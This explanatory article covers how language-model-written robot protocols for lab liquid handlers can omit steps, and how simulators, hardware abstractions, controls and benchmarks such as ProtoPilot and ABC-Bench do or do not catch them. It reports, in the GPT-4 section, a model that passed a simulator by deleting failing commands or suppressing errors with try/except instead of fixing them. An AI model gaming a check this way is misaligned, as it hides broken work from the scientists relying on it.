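# Robot code written by language models for laboratory instruments: missing steps, and the hardware abstractions and checkers meant to catch them

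## How robots run a laboratory protocol, and what a missing step does

Laboratory automation is the use of robots and computer-controlled instruments to carry out experiments that people would otherwise do by hand. The main robot used in biology is the liquid handler, which moves measured volumes of liquid between wells and tubes with disposable pipette tips. Wells are small cups in a plastic plate, usually 96 to a plate, and each holds one reaction. The robot follows a protocol, which is an ordered list of commands. Scientists or automation engineers used to write the protocols, but since 2023 some have been written by large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that produce prose and code on request.

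Opentrons, a New York maker of liquid handlers, offers this as a product. Its chief executive, James Atwood, described how it works in *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* (Demaitre, 2026). A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, the software retrieves related examples from the company's manuals and stored protocols, and the model writes a Python program. The scientist can read and edit the program before the run.

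Such a program can be valid Python and still omit a step that the experiment needs. Some omissions stop the robot within seconds. Others cause a silent failure, in which the run finishes without an error message but the data are wrong or meaningless.

### One experiment, three instruments

PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, copies a chosen stretch of DNA. A thermocycler repeatedly heats and cools the plate. Heat separates the two DNA strands. As the plate cools, short pieces of DNA called primers attach at the ends of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme builds the missing strand. The enzyme, the building blocks and a fluorescent dye come as one prepared liquid, the master mix. The dye glows more brightly as copies accumulate, and a fluorescence reader can measure the glow, which makes the method quantitative PCR (qPCR).

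If a well starts with N₀ copies, then after n cycles it holds

N = N₀ × (1 + E)ⁿ

where E, the efficiency, is 1 when every copy doubles in every cycle and 0 when nothing copies at all. A hundred copies become about 107 billion after 30 perfect cycles. The usual readout is the cycle at which the light crosses a set threshold, the Ct value, and a low Ct means plenty of DNA at the start. A well stays dark if N₀ is zero, because there was no DNA to copy. It also stays dark if E is zero, because the chemistry never ran. Most of the trouble with missing steps comes from that ambiguity.

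The liquid handler fills the wells first. The sketch below is for the OT-2, a low-cost Opentrons robot, and follows the template Opentrons publishes for it. It prepares eight wells: five samples, one positive control (DNA known to contain the target) and two no-template controls, which get water instead of DNA.

```python
metadata = {"apiLevel": "2.29"}

def run(protocol):
    tips  = protocol.load_labware("opentrons_96_tiprack_20ul", 3)
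    tubes = protocol.load_labware(
        "opentrons_24_tuberack_nest_1.5ml_snapcap", 2)
    tc    = protocol.load_module("thermocyclerModuleV2")
    plate = tc.load_labware("opentrons_96_wellplate_200ul_pcr_full_skirt")
    p20   = protocol.load_instrument("p20_single_gen2", "left",
                                     tip_racks=[tips])

    wells = plate.wells()[:8]
    t = tubes.wells()   # t[0] master mix, t[1] to t[5] samples,
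                        # t[6] positive control, t[7] water
    tc.open_lid()

    # master mix into all eight wells
    p20.transfer(15, t[0], wells, new_tip="always")

    # sample DNA into the first five
    for source, well in zip(t[1:6], wells[:5]):
        p20.transfer(5, source, well, mix_after=(3, 10))

    # positive control, then water into the last two
    p20.transfer(5, t[6], wells[5], mix_after=(3, 10))
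    p20.transfer(5, t[7], wells[6:], new_tip="always", mix_after=(3, 10))

    tc.close_lid()
    tc.set_lid_temperature(105)
    tc.execute_profile(
        steps=[{"temperature": 95, "hold_time_seconds": 15},
               {"temperature": 60, "hold_time_seconds": 60}],
        repetitions=40, block_max_volume=20)
```

In each `transfer`, the robot picks up a tip, lowers it into the source tube, draws up liquid (aspirates), moves to the well, releases the liquid (dispenses) and throws the tip away. The setting `mix_after=(3, 10)` makes the pipette draw up and release 10 µL three times in the well, which mixes the two liquids. A correct run uses 16 tips and leaves 20 µL in each well.

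The last lines control the thermocycler. Opentrons' *Thermocycler Module* explains that pipettes can reach the plate only when the lid is open. A temperature profile controls only the block under the plate, so the program has to set the lid temperature separately. The program also has to state the volume per well, or the thermocycler defaults to 25 µL.

None of this module's commands measures fluorescence. A laboratory can move the plate to a separate fluorescence reader after the last cycle, which gives one final value per well. A qPCR curve requires moving the filled plate to a combined instrument that alternates between cycling and reading. The code for the fluorescence reader is even shorter, something like `read_fluorescence(plate)`. The reader returns a number for every well it scans, even if the well is empty.

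### Running without feedback

The OT-2 is an open-loop machine, meaning that it carries out commands without measuring their effect. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ships with no monitoring of aspiration or dispensing, no detection of liquid level, and no error reporting beyond Python's own exceptions. When the program calls for 15 µL from a tube, the tip goes down to a default height of 1 mm above the bottom, the plunger rises, and the arm moves on. If the tube is empty, the tip fills with air, and the run log looks the same as it would if the tip had drawn liquid.

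The software catches some mistakes. According to Opentrons' *Liquid Control*, a command to dispense more than the pipette contains now raises an error, whereas up to version 2.16 of the programming interface, the software ignored the surplus and dispensed whatever was there. Trying to aspirate with no tip attached also raises an error. But these checks compare a command with earlier commands to track the state of the pipette, and users don't have to tell the software what is in the wells. Even when the software gives a warning, the robot's actions may not change. Opentrons' *Warnings and errors* notes that in the company's graphical editor, a user can save and run a protocol that overflows a well, and the robot will still dispense the chosen amount.

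More expensive liquid handlers give feedback. Those from Hamilton and Tecan, which cost $100,000 to $300,000, record pressure in the pipette while it works, and Hamilton's software compares the trace with an expected one. Opentrons' newer robot, the Flex, has pressure sensors that detect the surface of a liquid, and an Opentrons hardware page describes an optical switch that confirms whether a tip is attached. Opentrons' *Loading Pipettes* states that the liquid check is off by default and can take 5 to 50 seconds per probe, which gives a laboratory that fills whole plates a reason to leave it off.

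### Eight wells and three omissions

Each well in the example needs 15 µL of master mix, which includes the primers, and 5 µL of DNA or water. Deleting lines from the program shows what a missing step does.

In case A, the line that adds master mix is missing. Every well receives only 5 µL of DNA or water, so E is zero everywhere. In case B, only the loop that adds sample DNA is missing. The five sample wells hold 15 µL of working master mix but no DNA, so N₀ is zero, while the three control wells are complete. In case C, all the transfers are missing, and the thermocycler spends more than an hour heating and cooling an empty plate. All three programs are valid Python and would run to the end on an OT-2.

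| | In each sample well | Samples | Positive control | No-template controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct run | 20 µL, complete | bright if the target is present | bright | dark |
| Case A: no master mix | 5 µL of DNA | dark | dark (fails) | dark (pass) |
| Case B: no sample DNA | 15 µL of master mix | dark | bright (passes) | dark (pass) |
| Case C: no transfers | nothing | dark | dark (fails) | dark (pass) |

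The positive control has a known N₀ above zero, so if it stays dark, the chemistry failed or never took place. Cases A and C both give this result, as would a spoiled enzyme, so the control alone can't identify the cause. A person looking at the deck could tell case A from case C at once, since case A uses eight tips and case C uses none.

The no-template controls reveal none of the three. They are meant to detect stray DNA, and they pass if they stay dark, but an empty well also stays dark. A dark control is therefore informative only if the well received everything except the DNA. *Multiplexed CRISPR-based microfluidic platform for clinical testing of respiratory viruses* describes a clinical protocol in which staff make this control by adding 10 µL of water to 40 µL of master mix. The positive control contains 40 µL of the same mix plus synthetic RNA for every target on the panel, and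 all of the targets must light up.

Case B is hard to detect because every control passes and the five samples look like true negatives. An internal control, a second target that any genuine sample should contain, would expose the error. The COVID-19 test kit from the CDC, the US public-health agency, includes a reaction for a human gene, RNase P, to check the sample itself. *A Novel Multiplex qRT-PCR Assay to Detect SARS-CoV-2 Infection* uses the same gene to decide whether a negative result is valid. A sample counts as negative only if the virus signal is absent and RNase P appears before cycle 35, and if neither appears, the sample is invalid. Under that rule, case B would return five invalid results instead of five false negatives. The internal control has to come from the sample, because a synthetic one added to the master mix would glow in case B as well. Many research samples, such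 as purified bacterial DNA, contain no human gene to detect.

### Four kinds of omission

Cases A to C are all missing liquid: a reagent or sample that the program never tells the robot to move.

A program may also put all the liquid in place but omit a device action, such as opening a lid, closing a latch or starting a heater. Commands like these usually have a precondition, a fact that must hold before the command may run. For example, Opentrons' graphical editor rejects a plate move while the heater-shaker latch that holds the plate is closed. Lid commands were among those missing from a PCR workflow written with PRISM, a planning system that rehearses plate transfers in a simulated laboratory. A missing device action doesn't always stop the run. If the program above lost the line that sets the lid temperature, the profile would still run under an unheated lid, and water would probably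 condense there and leave the reactions more concentrated than intended.

Protocols also include auxiliary steps that a trained person does without thinking, such as mixing, changing the tip and peeling the seal off a plate. Default settings can cause a robot to skip some of these steps. According to Opentrons' *Complex Command Parameters*, `transfer` uses one tip for the whole command by default. Suppose a model condenses the sketch into a single `transfer` from all the DNA tubes and the water tube, and leaves out `new_tip="always"`. The tip that has just touched the positive control then goes into the water and on to the no-template controls, which may give a positive signal and so reveal the omission. The related command `distribute` can skip steps even when they are in the code. It keeps one tip even when the program specifies `"always"`, and it ignores `mix_after`.

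In the last kind, the code is complete but the robot fails to deliver the liquid. Setty and colleagues list a missing tip, an air bubble, leftover liquid in a reused tip and a missed dispense. Small volumes leave little margin for error. Emptying a tip fully usually takes an extra push of air, which the Flex supplies by default and the OT-2's basic dispense command does not. Reading the code will not reveal these failures, but they belong here because they leave the well in the same state as a missing line would.

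### What can go wrong, and how much of it is on record

The evidence of equipment damage consists mostly of manufacturers' warnings. Opentrons warns that a wrong value in the command that touches a tip to the wall of a well can force the tip across the wall and damage the pipette. The evidence for damage from missing steps is indirect. Opentrons' *Thermocycler Error Codes* lists ERR507 for a lid that is closed when it must be open, so the engineers clearly expected this situation. It is a safe inference that a robot arm from another maker would press a plate down onto the closed lid if no software connected the arm to the lid's status.

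Automated laboratories already lose samples. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes nights at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the line stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. The failure in case A is harder to notice. The calculated loss is 5 µL of each sample, which goes into a well where it cannot react. If that was the last of a patient's sample, the test cannot be rerun. Case C does less harm, although it looks like a bigger mistake, because the tubes stay full and only machine time is lost.

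False results are the harm that worries researchers most in this field. Setty and colleagues argue that a silent failure in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses each experiment from the results of the last, yields "corrupted data that compounds". *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the things that can invalidate a sound plan. Researchers understand well how a silent failure produces false results, but it is much less clear how often model-written code causes this in ordinary use, partly because silent failures are inherently hard to count. Setty and colleagues planted the failures they studied, so their work doesn't show how often such failures occur. The A-Lab had to correct a prominent 2023 paper after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new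 and whether the data supported the claims, but neither complaint concerned a missing command.

The danger to people depends on what is in the tubes, and water, DNA and enzyme pose none. *PREVENT* (2025), on mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, lists spills, broken glass, toxic exposure, fire and explosion, and notes that such hazards have killed people. A robot may also drop a vial, or reach for one that is not there, without detecting the error. *Safe-SDL* (2026) adds that laboratory safety rules are written for settings where a trained person is present to notice a reaction running hot and step in. The deaths come from laboratory work in general, and it is a plausible extrapolation that a line missing from generated code could also lead to an injury.

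### Levels of hardware abstraction

Hardware abstraction is software between the code and the instruments that offers common commands and hides each device's details. It comes in layers.

The lowest level is the device driver, which exchanges short messages with one machine. Opentrons' *Thermocycler G-Codes* lists M126 to open the thermocycler's lid, M127 to close it and M119 to report its position, which can be open, closed, in between or unknown. The position is unknown if the motor has not found its reference position since start-up. Commands at this level deal with motors and temperatures, not plates or reactions.

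The software layer above the drivers models the deck and its liquids. The Python sketch is written at this level, where `open_lid()` stands in for M126 and `plate["A1"]` for a set of coordinates. The software tracks which tips the robot has used. It may also keep a record of what each well contains and update it after every transfer, which is called state tracking. On the OT-2, that record depends on the protocol's author, because a Python protocol need not define its liquids, as Opentrons' *Protocol Visualization* confirms.

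An orchestrator coordinates several instruments. In the qPCR example, it would tell an arm to carry the plate from the liquid handler to the cycler, wait for the cycler to finish, and send the plate on. Typical problems at this level include deadlocks, in which each machine is waiting for another, and plates that spend unequal times at a critical step. Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run* describes a trial run that checks for both. Most preconditions that involve both a lid and an arm belong in the orchestrator, because neither device's driver has information about the other device.

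A protocol language describes the experiment and leaves the motions to lower-level software. At Emerald Cloud Lab, which customers operate over the internet, the *Transfer* command moves an amount of sample from given sources to given destinations, and might use a pipette, a syringe or, for powders, a spatula. Autoprotocol, an open format with a Python library, breaks liquid handling into smaller steps such as aspirate, dispense and mix, each with settings that a user can override. A high-level command can prevent omissions, because the programmer who implements "run PCR" can include the lid movements for everyone who uses it. It can also hide omissions, as the one-tip default does. No layer can add a sample that is missing from the protocol unless someone has specified in the software that the reaction requires one.

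### Kinds of check

Ordinary code usually comes with a set of tests. In *Agentic Intelligence for the Physical World*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that code for robots and laboratories does not, so someone has to build a way to evaluate it, and that evaluation can be wrong. Laboratories can use six kinds of check, and the three cases fare very differently under them.

A syntax check tests whether the program is well-formed and calls commands that exist. Cases A, B and C all pass because deleting a complete line leaves valid code.

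A simulator runs the protocol without moving the robot. It finds commands that contradict one another, such as a transfer after the tip rack has run out. A missing step tends to make this test easier to pass, since a shorter program needs fewer tips. Newer simulators also draw the deck step by step, so that a person can watch the wells fill, although on the OT-2 the colours appear only if the author has labelled the liquids. A digital twin is a simulator that also models the geometry of the room, so it can detect that a plate would hit a closed lid, but it may not detect that a well has been left empty.

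Written rules state what a correct experiment must include. A rule that every reaction well receives master mix catches cases A and C, while case B needs a rule that every sample well receives a sample. Software that tracks what each well contains could apply both rules automatically, but someone has to think of each rule first.

A language model can compare the protocol with the description of the experiment and look for gaps that no rule covers. A model with this job is called a validator agent. It may be the same model that wrote the code, in which case it may well overlook a step that it left out. Li and colleagues note that model-written checks often come from the model that wrote the program.

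Sensors are the natural defence against liquid that was commanded but not delivered during a run, but they are less effective against missing lines of code. With automatic detection on, the Flex checks for liquid before each aspiration. The program in case C contains no aspirations, so the check never runs. The program's author could add a command that requires liquid in all eight wells before cycling begins. This would stop case C, but cases A and B would still pass because their wells hold some liquid, though the wrong liquid. Camera images also have to be interpreted, and the interpretation can be wrong. In one test of robot handling that Li and colleagues cite, the best of thirteen image-reading models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 at telling success from failure, where guessing scores 0.5.

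The oldest check is to look at the final outcome, which in qPCR means looking at the controls. *Molecular Diagnostic Tools against SARS-CoV-2 in Poland in 2022* calls for a positive control on every plate, alongside the patients' samples. The 2025 revision of MIQE, the field's main guidelines, covers the whole workflow from sample handling to data analysis, according to *MIQE 2.0 and the Urgent Need to Rethink qPCR Standards* (Bustin, 2025). Controls test the real plate and don't require access to the code. But their results come only after the run, when the DNA in case A has already been used up. A laboratory without an internal control would also approve case B.

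## Scripts tested in the robot maker's simulator: GPT-4 in 2023, LabscriptAI, ProtoPilot and ABC-Bench

Opentrons supplies a simulator, `opentrons_simulate`, with the Python library for its robots. A simulated run produces either a list of commands or an error message, which another program can pass back to a language model. This gave researchers a ready-made test of whether a model could write robot code, and several of their published success rates count the scripts that passed this test or a similar one.

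### Sending the error message back to GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within a week, Inagaki, Kato and colleagues in Japan were using it to program an OT-2, and they described the results that April in *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023). Their software sends a request to the model, extracts the Python script from the reply and runs it in the simulator. If the simulator raises an error, the software sends the error message back to the model and asks for a corrected script. This repeats until a script runs to completion or five rounds have passed, and no person edits the code in between.

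The task was to change the liquid medium on cultured cells. One prompt spelled out each step and the exact labware, while the other gave only the goal and a rough list of equipment.

| Instructions | Model | Passed at the first attempt | Passed within five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Step by step | GPT-4 | 13 of 22 | 21 of 22 |
| Goal only | GPT-3.5 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
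| Goal only | GPT-4 | 3 of 17 | 12 of 17 |

Most of GPT-4's remaining failures happened because OpenAI's servers were busy. Excluding those sessions, its success rate was 100% with detailed instructions and 92% with only the goal.

Python raised some of the errors, for example over a misspelled name or a faulty indent. Opentrons' software raised the others, when a script specified the wrong version of the programming interface, lacked the structure of an Opentrons protocol, or was sound code that the robot could not have carried out. GPT-3.5 made 38 errors in its ten step-by-step sessions. Half were syntax errors, and only five involved an experiment that the robot could not carry out. GPT-4 made no syntax errors in its first ten sessions. Some of its scripts referred to files that did not exist, most likely because they used labware names missing from Opentrons' catalogue, and others contained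 commands that the robot could not follow.

A missing command causes one of these errors only if a later command depends on it. A script that never picks up a tip fails at the next aspiration. Leaving out the step that adds fresh medium causes no error, because no later command depends on it, so the script passes even though it would leave the cells dry.

GPT-4 did fill in some steps missing from the prompt. The goal-only prompt named PBS (a salt solution) and D-MEM (a growth medium) without explaining what either was for. GPT-4 wrote a script that washed the cells with PBS and then added D-MEM, in volumes that Inagaki and colleagues judged biologically acceptable.

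The model did worse with longer instructions. The group had it turn the written steps of a cell-viability test from Opentrons' protocol library into code. The script passed the simulator, but a close reading showed that it "merely circumvented errors" and did not carry out the operations. This can easily happen in a loop like theirs, because the model's only feedback is the error message. The model can get rid of the message without correcting the faulty command, either by deleting the command or by wrapping it in Python's `try` and `except`, which let a program continue after an error.

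It's hard to know how much this affects the numbers in the table. Of GPT-4's 33 passing scripts, 17 had gone through at least one round of repair. A script passed if it completed the simulation, so the counts would include any script that the model had repaired by deleting code. Inagaki and colleagues suggest splitting long protocols into separate functions, but caution that they tested only one protocol thoroughly.

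### Coscientist and the robot's manual

Error messages often identify a wrong command without showing the right one. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the OT-2 documentation to search. Their system, Coscientist, uses GPT-4 as a planner that can search the web, run Python, look up documentation and send code to an instrument. The group converted each section of the documentation into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. When the planner sends a query, the software converts it into a vector too and returns the sections with the most similar vectors.

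In the first trials on the robot, it drew patterns in coloured liquid: every other row in one colour, a red cross, a yellow rectangle and a blue diagonal. The results were close to the requests. These tasks are easy, but they are good tests for omissions because anyone looking at the plate can see a skipped well.

The harder trial used a heater-shaker module that Opentrons had released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist planned two chemical reactions, calculated the volumes and wrote the protocol, but used a wrong method name for the module. After it consulted the documentation and corrected the name, the protocol ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction. People moved the plates by hand, so the code needed no commands for a robotic arm.

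Coscientist also wrote code in Emerald Cloud Lab's own language to analyse a caffeine sample there. The code ran successfully, but the results showed that an air bubble had entered the instrument with the sample. Checking the script would not have revealed the bubble, because the script did not cause it. Boiko and colleagues cite this as a reason to develop automated quality control for such laboratories.

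### What the Opentrons simulator checks

According to Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate*, the simulator uses virtual hardware by default. It raises an exception if the run has a problem. Otherwise, it returns a run log listing the commands the robot would carry out, down to a single aspiration inside a mix inside a transfer.

Like other simulators, the Opentrons simulator finds commands that conflict with one another. It also finds commands that conflict with Opentrons' own definitions, such as those using a labware name that does not exist. These checks do not catch a missing step, because there is no command to check.

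Liquid in the wells is a partial exception, because the software can track it. Opentrons' *Labware and Trash Containers* describes three commands, available since version 2.22 of the programming interface, for declaring how much liquid each well holds at the start. One of them, `load_empty`, marks wells as empty. If a script declares nothing for a well, the software treats its volume as unknown rather than zero and does not track that well for the rest of the protocol.

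The program in the eight-well example declares no liquids, so the simulator has no record that the wells are empty when the transfers are missing. Nothing in the documentation of the thermocycler commands indicates that cycling depends on what the wells contain. On this evidence, the simulator would accept all three faulty versions, including the one that heats an empty plate.

Declaring the liquids would not be enough by itself, since something still has to compare the tracked volume with the intended one. Opentrons' *Wells and Liquids* lists a command, `current_liquid_volume`, that returns the tracked figure. Going by those descriptions, a few more lines in the eight-well program would turn the omission into an error:

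```python
# at the start, after loading the plate
plate.load_empty(wells)

# after the transfers, before tc.close_lid()
for well in wells:
    if well.current_liquid_volume() < 20:
        raise RuntimeError(f"{well} holds less than 20 µL")
```

Each of the three faulty versions leaves some wells below 20 µL, so all three would now fail in simulation. The check covers only volume, so a well holding 20 µL of water would pass. Someone also has to think to write the check, and a model that leaves out a transfer may leave out the check too.

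Opentrons' graphical editor checks liquid volumes more closely than a bare Python script does. According to Opentrons, it warns the user if a step takes more liquid than the source well holds, but the user can still run the protocol, as they can when a well would overflow.

The pressure sensors on the Flex can check whether a well contains liquid. Opentrons explains that `require_liquid_presence` pauses the run if the well is empty, while `detect_liquid_presence` only returns True or False and the run continues either way. A generated script that calls `detect_liquid_presence` and ignores the result appears to check for liquid but does not protect against an empty well. Simulation cannot test the sensors, because there is no liquid for them to touch. It may also fail to flag a missing sensor. In one set of release notes, Opentrons listed as a known issue that the simulator raised no error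 when a script tried to detect liquid with nozzles that have no pressure sensor.

Opentrons relies on people to catch a missing step when no other command conflicts with the omission. In 2026 it promoted its step-by-step visualization tool for the Flex as a way for scientists to inspect AI-written protocols. Someone who scrubs to the end of the transfers would quickly spot eight empty wells, at least if the script labels its liquids. One skipped well is harder to find in a workflow that the company says can contain thousands of actions.

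### LabscriptAI, and scripts that fail on upload

*Autonomous Liquid-handling Robotics Scripting for Accessible and Responsible Protein Engineering* presents LabscriptAI, a system in which several language-model agents write and validate a script. Its developers built a benchmark of 55 tasks at four levels of difficulty, for several makes of liquid handler. LabscriptAI's scripts passed simulation for 49 of the tasks (89.1%). It outperformed four general models given the request directly (GPT-5, Claude 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and OpentronsAI, the script-writing product from the robot maker Opentrons.

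A reviewer of the preprint on Sciety, a site that collects preprint reviews, asked how many of those scripts would run on an Opentrons robot. The reviewer had seen scripts pass simulation and "then immediately throw errors when uploaded to the robot".

There are several plausible reasons for that. The laptop that runs the simulator may have a newer version of Opentrons' software than the robot. A laboratory's own labware definitions may be stored only on the laptop. The virtual hardware can also include any pipette or module that the script names, even if it isn't attached to the real robot. These failures do little harm, since the robot stops before it touches a sample. But because of them, 89.1% may overstate how many scripts would run on the robot, and whether those scripts are complete is a separate question.

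The same reviewer wanted a comparison with general coding agents, such as Claude Code or Cursor, given the same background material. That would be a fairer test, because a model that answers once, without a simulator to try its code in, is at a disadvantage that has little to do with how well it understands laboratory work.

LabscriptAI has also run real experiments. In a student challenge, 53 teams from five countries designed 298 variants of green fluorescent protein, a protein that glows under suitable light, and LabscriptAI automated making and measuring them. The best variant performed about as well as an extensively optimised one. In another project, LabscriptAI coordinated a large automated facility and robots inside fume hoods to improve an enzyme that uses formaldehyde, which is hazardous. This yielded a double mutant with seven times the catalytic efficiency.

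These are good results, and a script that skipped a whole reagent could hardly have produced them. They are weaker evidence that the scripts handled every well correctly. In the first project, a dark well could mean that the protein doesn't glow or that the reaction never received its reagents, and a dark qPCR well is ambiguous in the same way. People also oversaw the work as part of the system's safety measures, so the experiments tested the scripts together with human supervision.

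### ProtoPilot's three gates

ProtoPilot comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the company Genoria AI. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that a script can compile and still depart from the protocol, mix up wells, mishandle tips or switch a module between states in an unsafe order. ProtoPilot therefore turns a request into code in stages and checks each stage.

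A coordinating agent first breaks the experiment into modules. A second model, trained on protocol writing, drafts the steps of each module, and the coordinator sends back any draft that fails its criteria. The result is a standard operating procedure (SOP) that specifies every volume, time and piece of labware. A coding agent then adapts the SOP to a particular machine and writes the program. It draws on a library of reusable skills, such as laying out a deck or settling a quantity the protocol leaves vague, and the system revises this library as it works. Further validators compare the code with the protocol and check, among other things, that the liquid handling is complete.

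The group tested the system on 294 tasks derived from 98 established protocols. A script has to pass three gates:

1. The Python must be syntactically valid.
2. The parameters in the code must match those in the SOP for the device.
3. The manufacturer's software must be able to export the program. This step looks for two items in one deck slot, volumes outside the pipette's range, and labware that does not fit.

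Unlike the Opentrons simulator, the second gate compares the code with a description of the experiment. It should catch a transfer that is in the SOP but missing from the code, at least if the gate checks for parameters with no counterpart in the code. But if the SOP itself lacks a step, code that matches it will pass.

ProtoPilot passed 96.6% of the time on the main test, which was for a liquid handler made by the Chinese company MGI. The group also scored each system on protocol fidelity, roughly how closely the code follows the protocol. This is the published measure most directly related to missing steps. The table shows six of the thirteen systems.

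| System | Passed all three gates (%) | Protocol fidelity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| LabscriptAI | 64.6 | 97.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 35.0 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7 | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5 | 97.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 6.1 | 98.2 |

Pass rate and fidelity are almost unrelated in these results. GLM-5.1 passed the gates least often of all thirteen systems but had the second-highest fidelity, while ProtoPilot passed most often and ranked eighth in fidelity. The differences in fidelity among the leading systems are small, and a fidelity score is not a count of missing steps. Still, these data don't show that systems with higher pass rates write more complete protocols.

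ProtoPilot's large lead in the first column also calls for some caution, because its validators already check drafts against the kinds of criteria that the benchmark uses for scoring. A general model might close much of the gap if it received the gates' error messages and could try again. In the Japanese experiments, that kind of feedback quadrupled GPT-4's success rate on the goal-only task.

A smaller comparison used 34 tasks on each of four machines. On the OT-2, ProtoPilot passed 30 tasks (88.2%), while LabscriptAI and OpentronsAI each passed 11 (32.4%). OpentronsAI's low score is striking because it was built solely to program this family of robots. ProtoPilot's pass rate stayed between 85% and 91% on all four machines, but LabscriptAI's fell to 8.8% on a Tecan robot.

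LabscriptAI's own developers had reported a pass rate of 89.1%. That figure and the 32% come from benchmarks with different tasks and different definitions of passing, each built by the team whose system came first on it. The gap suggests that a pass rate depends on the test at least as much as on the code.

Jiang and colleagues then took ProtoPilot's protocols into the laboratory. In the simplest experiment, the robot had to put bacteria into 96 wells. All 96 turned cloudy with growth and the blank controls stayed clear, which is direct evidence that the robot skipped none of them. PCR tests of 24 bacterial colonies all gave a clear product. The system also built two plasmids (small rings of DNA) and attempted 16 altered versions of them. Sequencing confirmed 15, and the other failed at the DNA-copying stage.

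A longer DNA-assembly experiment went wrong twice before it worked. First, one set of primers copied unwanted DNA along with the target, so ProtoPilot redesigned them. Later, colonies grew on a control plate that should have stayed bare. ProtoPilot attributed this to an antibiotic that had lost its strength and too much liquid on the plates, and the control stayed bare under the revised procedure. Neither diagnosis involved a missing command, and the three gates don't check for either problem. The experiments also began with people answering ProtoPilot's questions about sequences, reagents and equipment, so there were chances to catch an omission before any code existed.

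### ABC-Bench: three runs on a real robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, comes closer to measuring omissions. It tests how well AI agents can do practical biology that someone could also misuse. One of its three tasks is to write an OT-2 script for a standard method of joining pieces of DNA. The agent can use Python, the web and the Opentrons simulator, and it decides when to submit.

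An automatic grader then checks that the script calculates the right volumes, loads suitable labware and modules, transfers the right reagents and includes the correct incubation. A script gets partial credit for each criterion it meets, so a missing reagent lowers the score even if the script runs in the simulator without errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.00 in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.93 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.90, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.51. The top two models' scores are good evidence that their scripts included all the required reagents and the incubation. This evidence covers only the steps that the grader checks, in one well-documented protocol and small variations on it.

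Nine biologists with programming experience averaged 0.20 on the same task, with up to five hours and no AI help. Liu and colleagues think the format lowered their scores, because many experts wouldn't normally approach laboratory work as a coding problem and the biologists had no early feedback on their scripts. The score is a poor guide to how often a professional automation engineer leaves out a step.

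For the laboratory trial, the group used a different model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and the newer Opentrons Flex. A human assistant gave the model the instructions from a commercial kit, webcam photographs of the deck, and a list of what each well held. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script. The assistant loaded each script without editing it and pasted any error message back to the model verbatim. Once a script compiled without errors, the robot ran it.

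The group did this three times, and all three runs produced correctly assembled DNA. The usual early mistakes were labware names that did not exactly match Opentrons' own and wrong commands for the gripper, the arm that moves plates around the deck. The model fixed these in one round after receiving the error message. No further errors occurred once the robot was running.

The check was to sequence the finished plasmids. This is a strict test for a missing ingredient, because the right plasmid would not form unless the DNA pieces were combined with each other and with the enzymes that join them. It is less sensitive to a missing step that only improves the yield. If a script skipped some mixing, fewer molecules might assemble correctly, but sequencing those that did would still give a perfect result.

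The trial shows that a model can write a complete script for a real robot, but three successes are too few to show that it does so reliably. If the true success rate were only 37%, three out of three would still happen about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

Liu and colleagues found it notable that the success rate was higher on the robot than in simulation. They hypothesize that the models in the simulated task could use the simulator but did not always test their work thoroughly before submitting it, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until none were left. This fits the pattern from 2023, when GPT-4 gained most from being made to try again. But the laboratory prompt also included the manufacturer's step-by-step instructions and photographs of the actual deck, either of which could have prevented mistakes. The published scores cover eight models but not o4-mini-high,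 so its three successes can't be compared directly with a simulation score.

### Pass rates and omissions

A script is fit to use only if it runs and also contains every step. In symbols,

P(fit to use) = P(passes) × P(complete, given that it passes)

A simulator pass rate is an upper limit on the share of usable scripts, because a script can pass and still lack a step. LabscriptAI's pass rate is 89.1%. If one in ten of its passing scripts lacked a step, about 80% of all its scripts would be usable, and if half did, about 45% would be, but the pass rate would be the same in both cases.

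More rounds of feedback raise a system's pass rate, but they may also make its scripts less complete if the model repairs errors by deleting commands. Inagaki and colleagues discovered one such case when they read the script. Nobody has measured how often this happens with newer models, which may well be better at correcting a command than GPT-4 was in 2023.

An expert could estimate the second factor by reading a random sample of passing scripts. If the expert finds no omissions in n scripts, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the expert found none in LabscriptAI's 49 passing scripts, the limit would be about 6%. Lowering it to about 1% would take 300 scripts. The estimate could still be too low, because experts can miss omissions.

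A program could do part of that reading. It could add up the transfers listed in the simulator's run log and compare what each well receives with a plan of the finished plate. ABC-Bench's grader makes a similar comparison for one protocol, but someone would have to write down the right answer for every new experiment. The log also covers only the robot and its own modules. If a separate arm carries the plate to another company's thermocycler, the log won't include that thermocycler's lid, and a missing lid command will show up only in a simulation of the whole laboratory, like the one PRISM uses.

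## PRISM: commands missing from a PCR workflow, and a simulated laboratory that catches them

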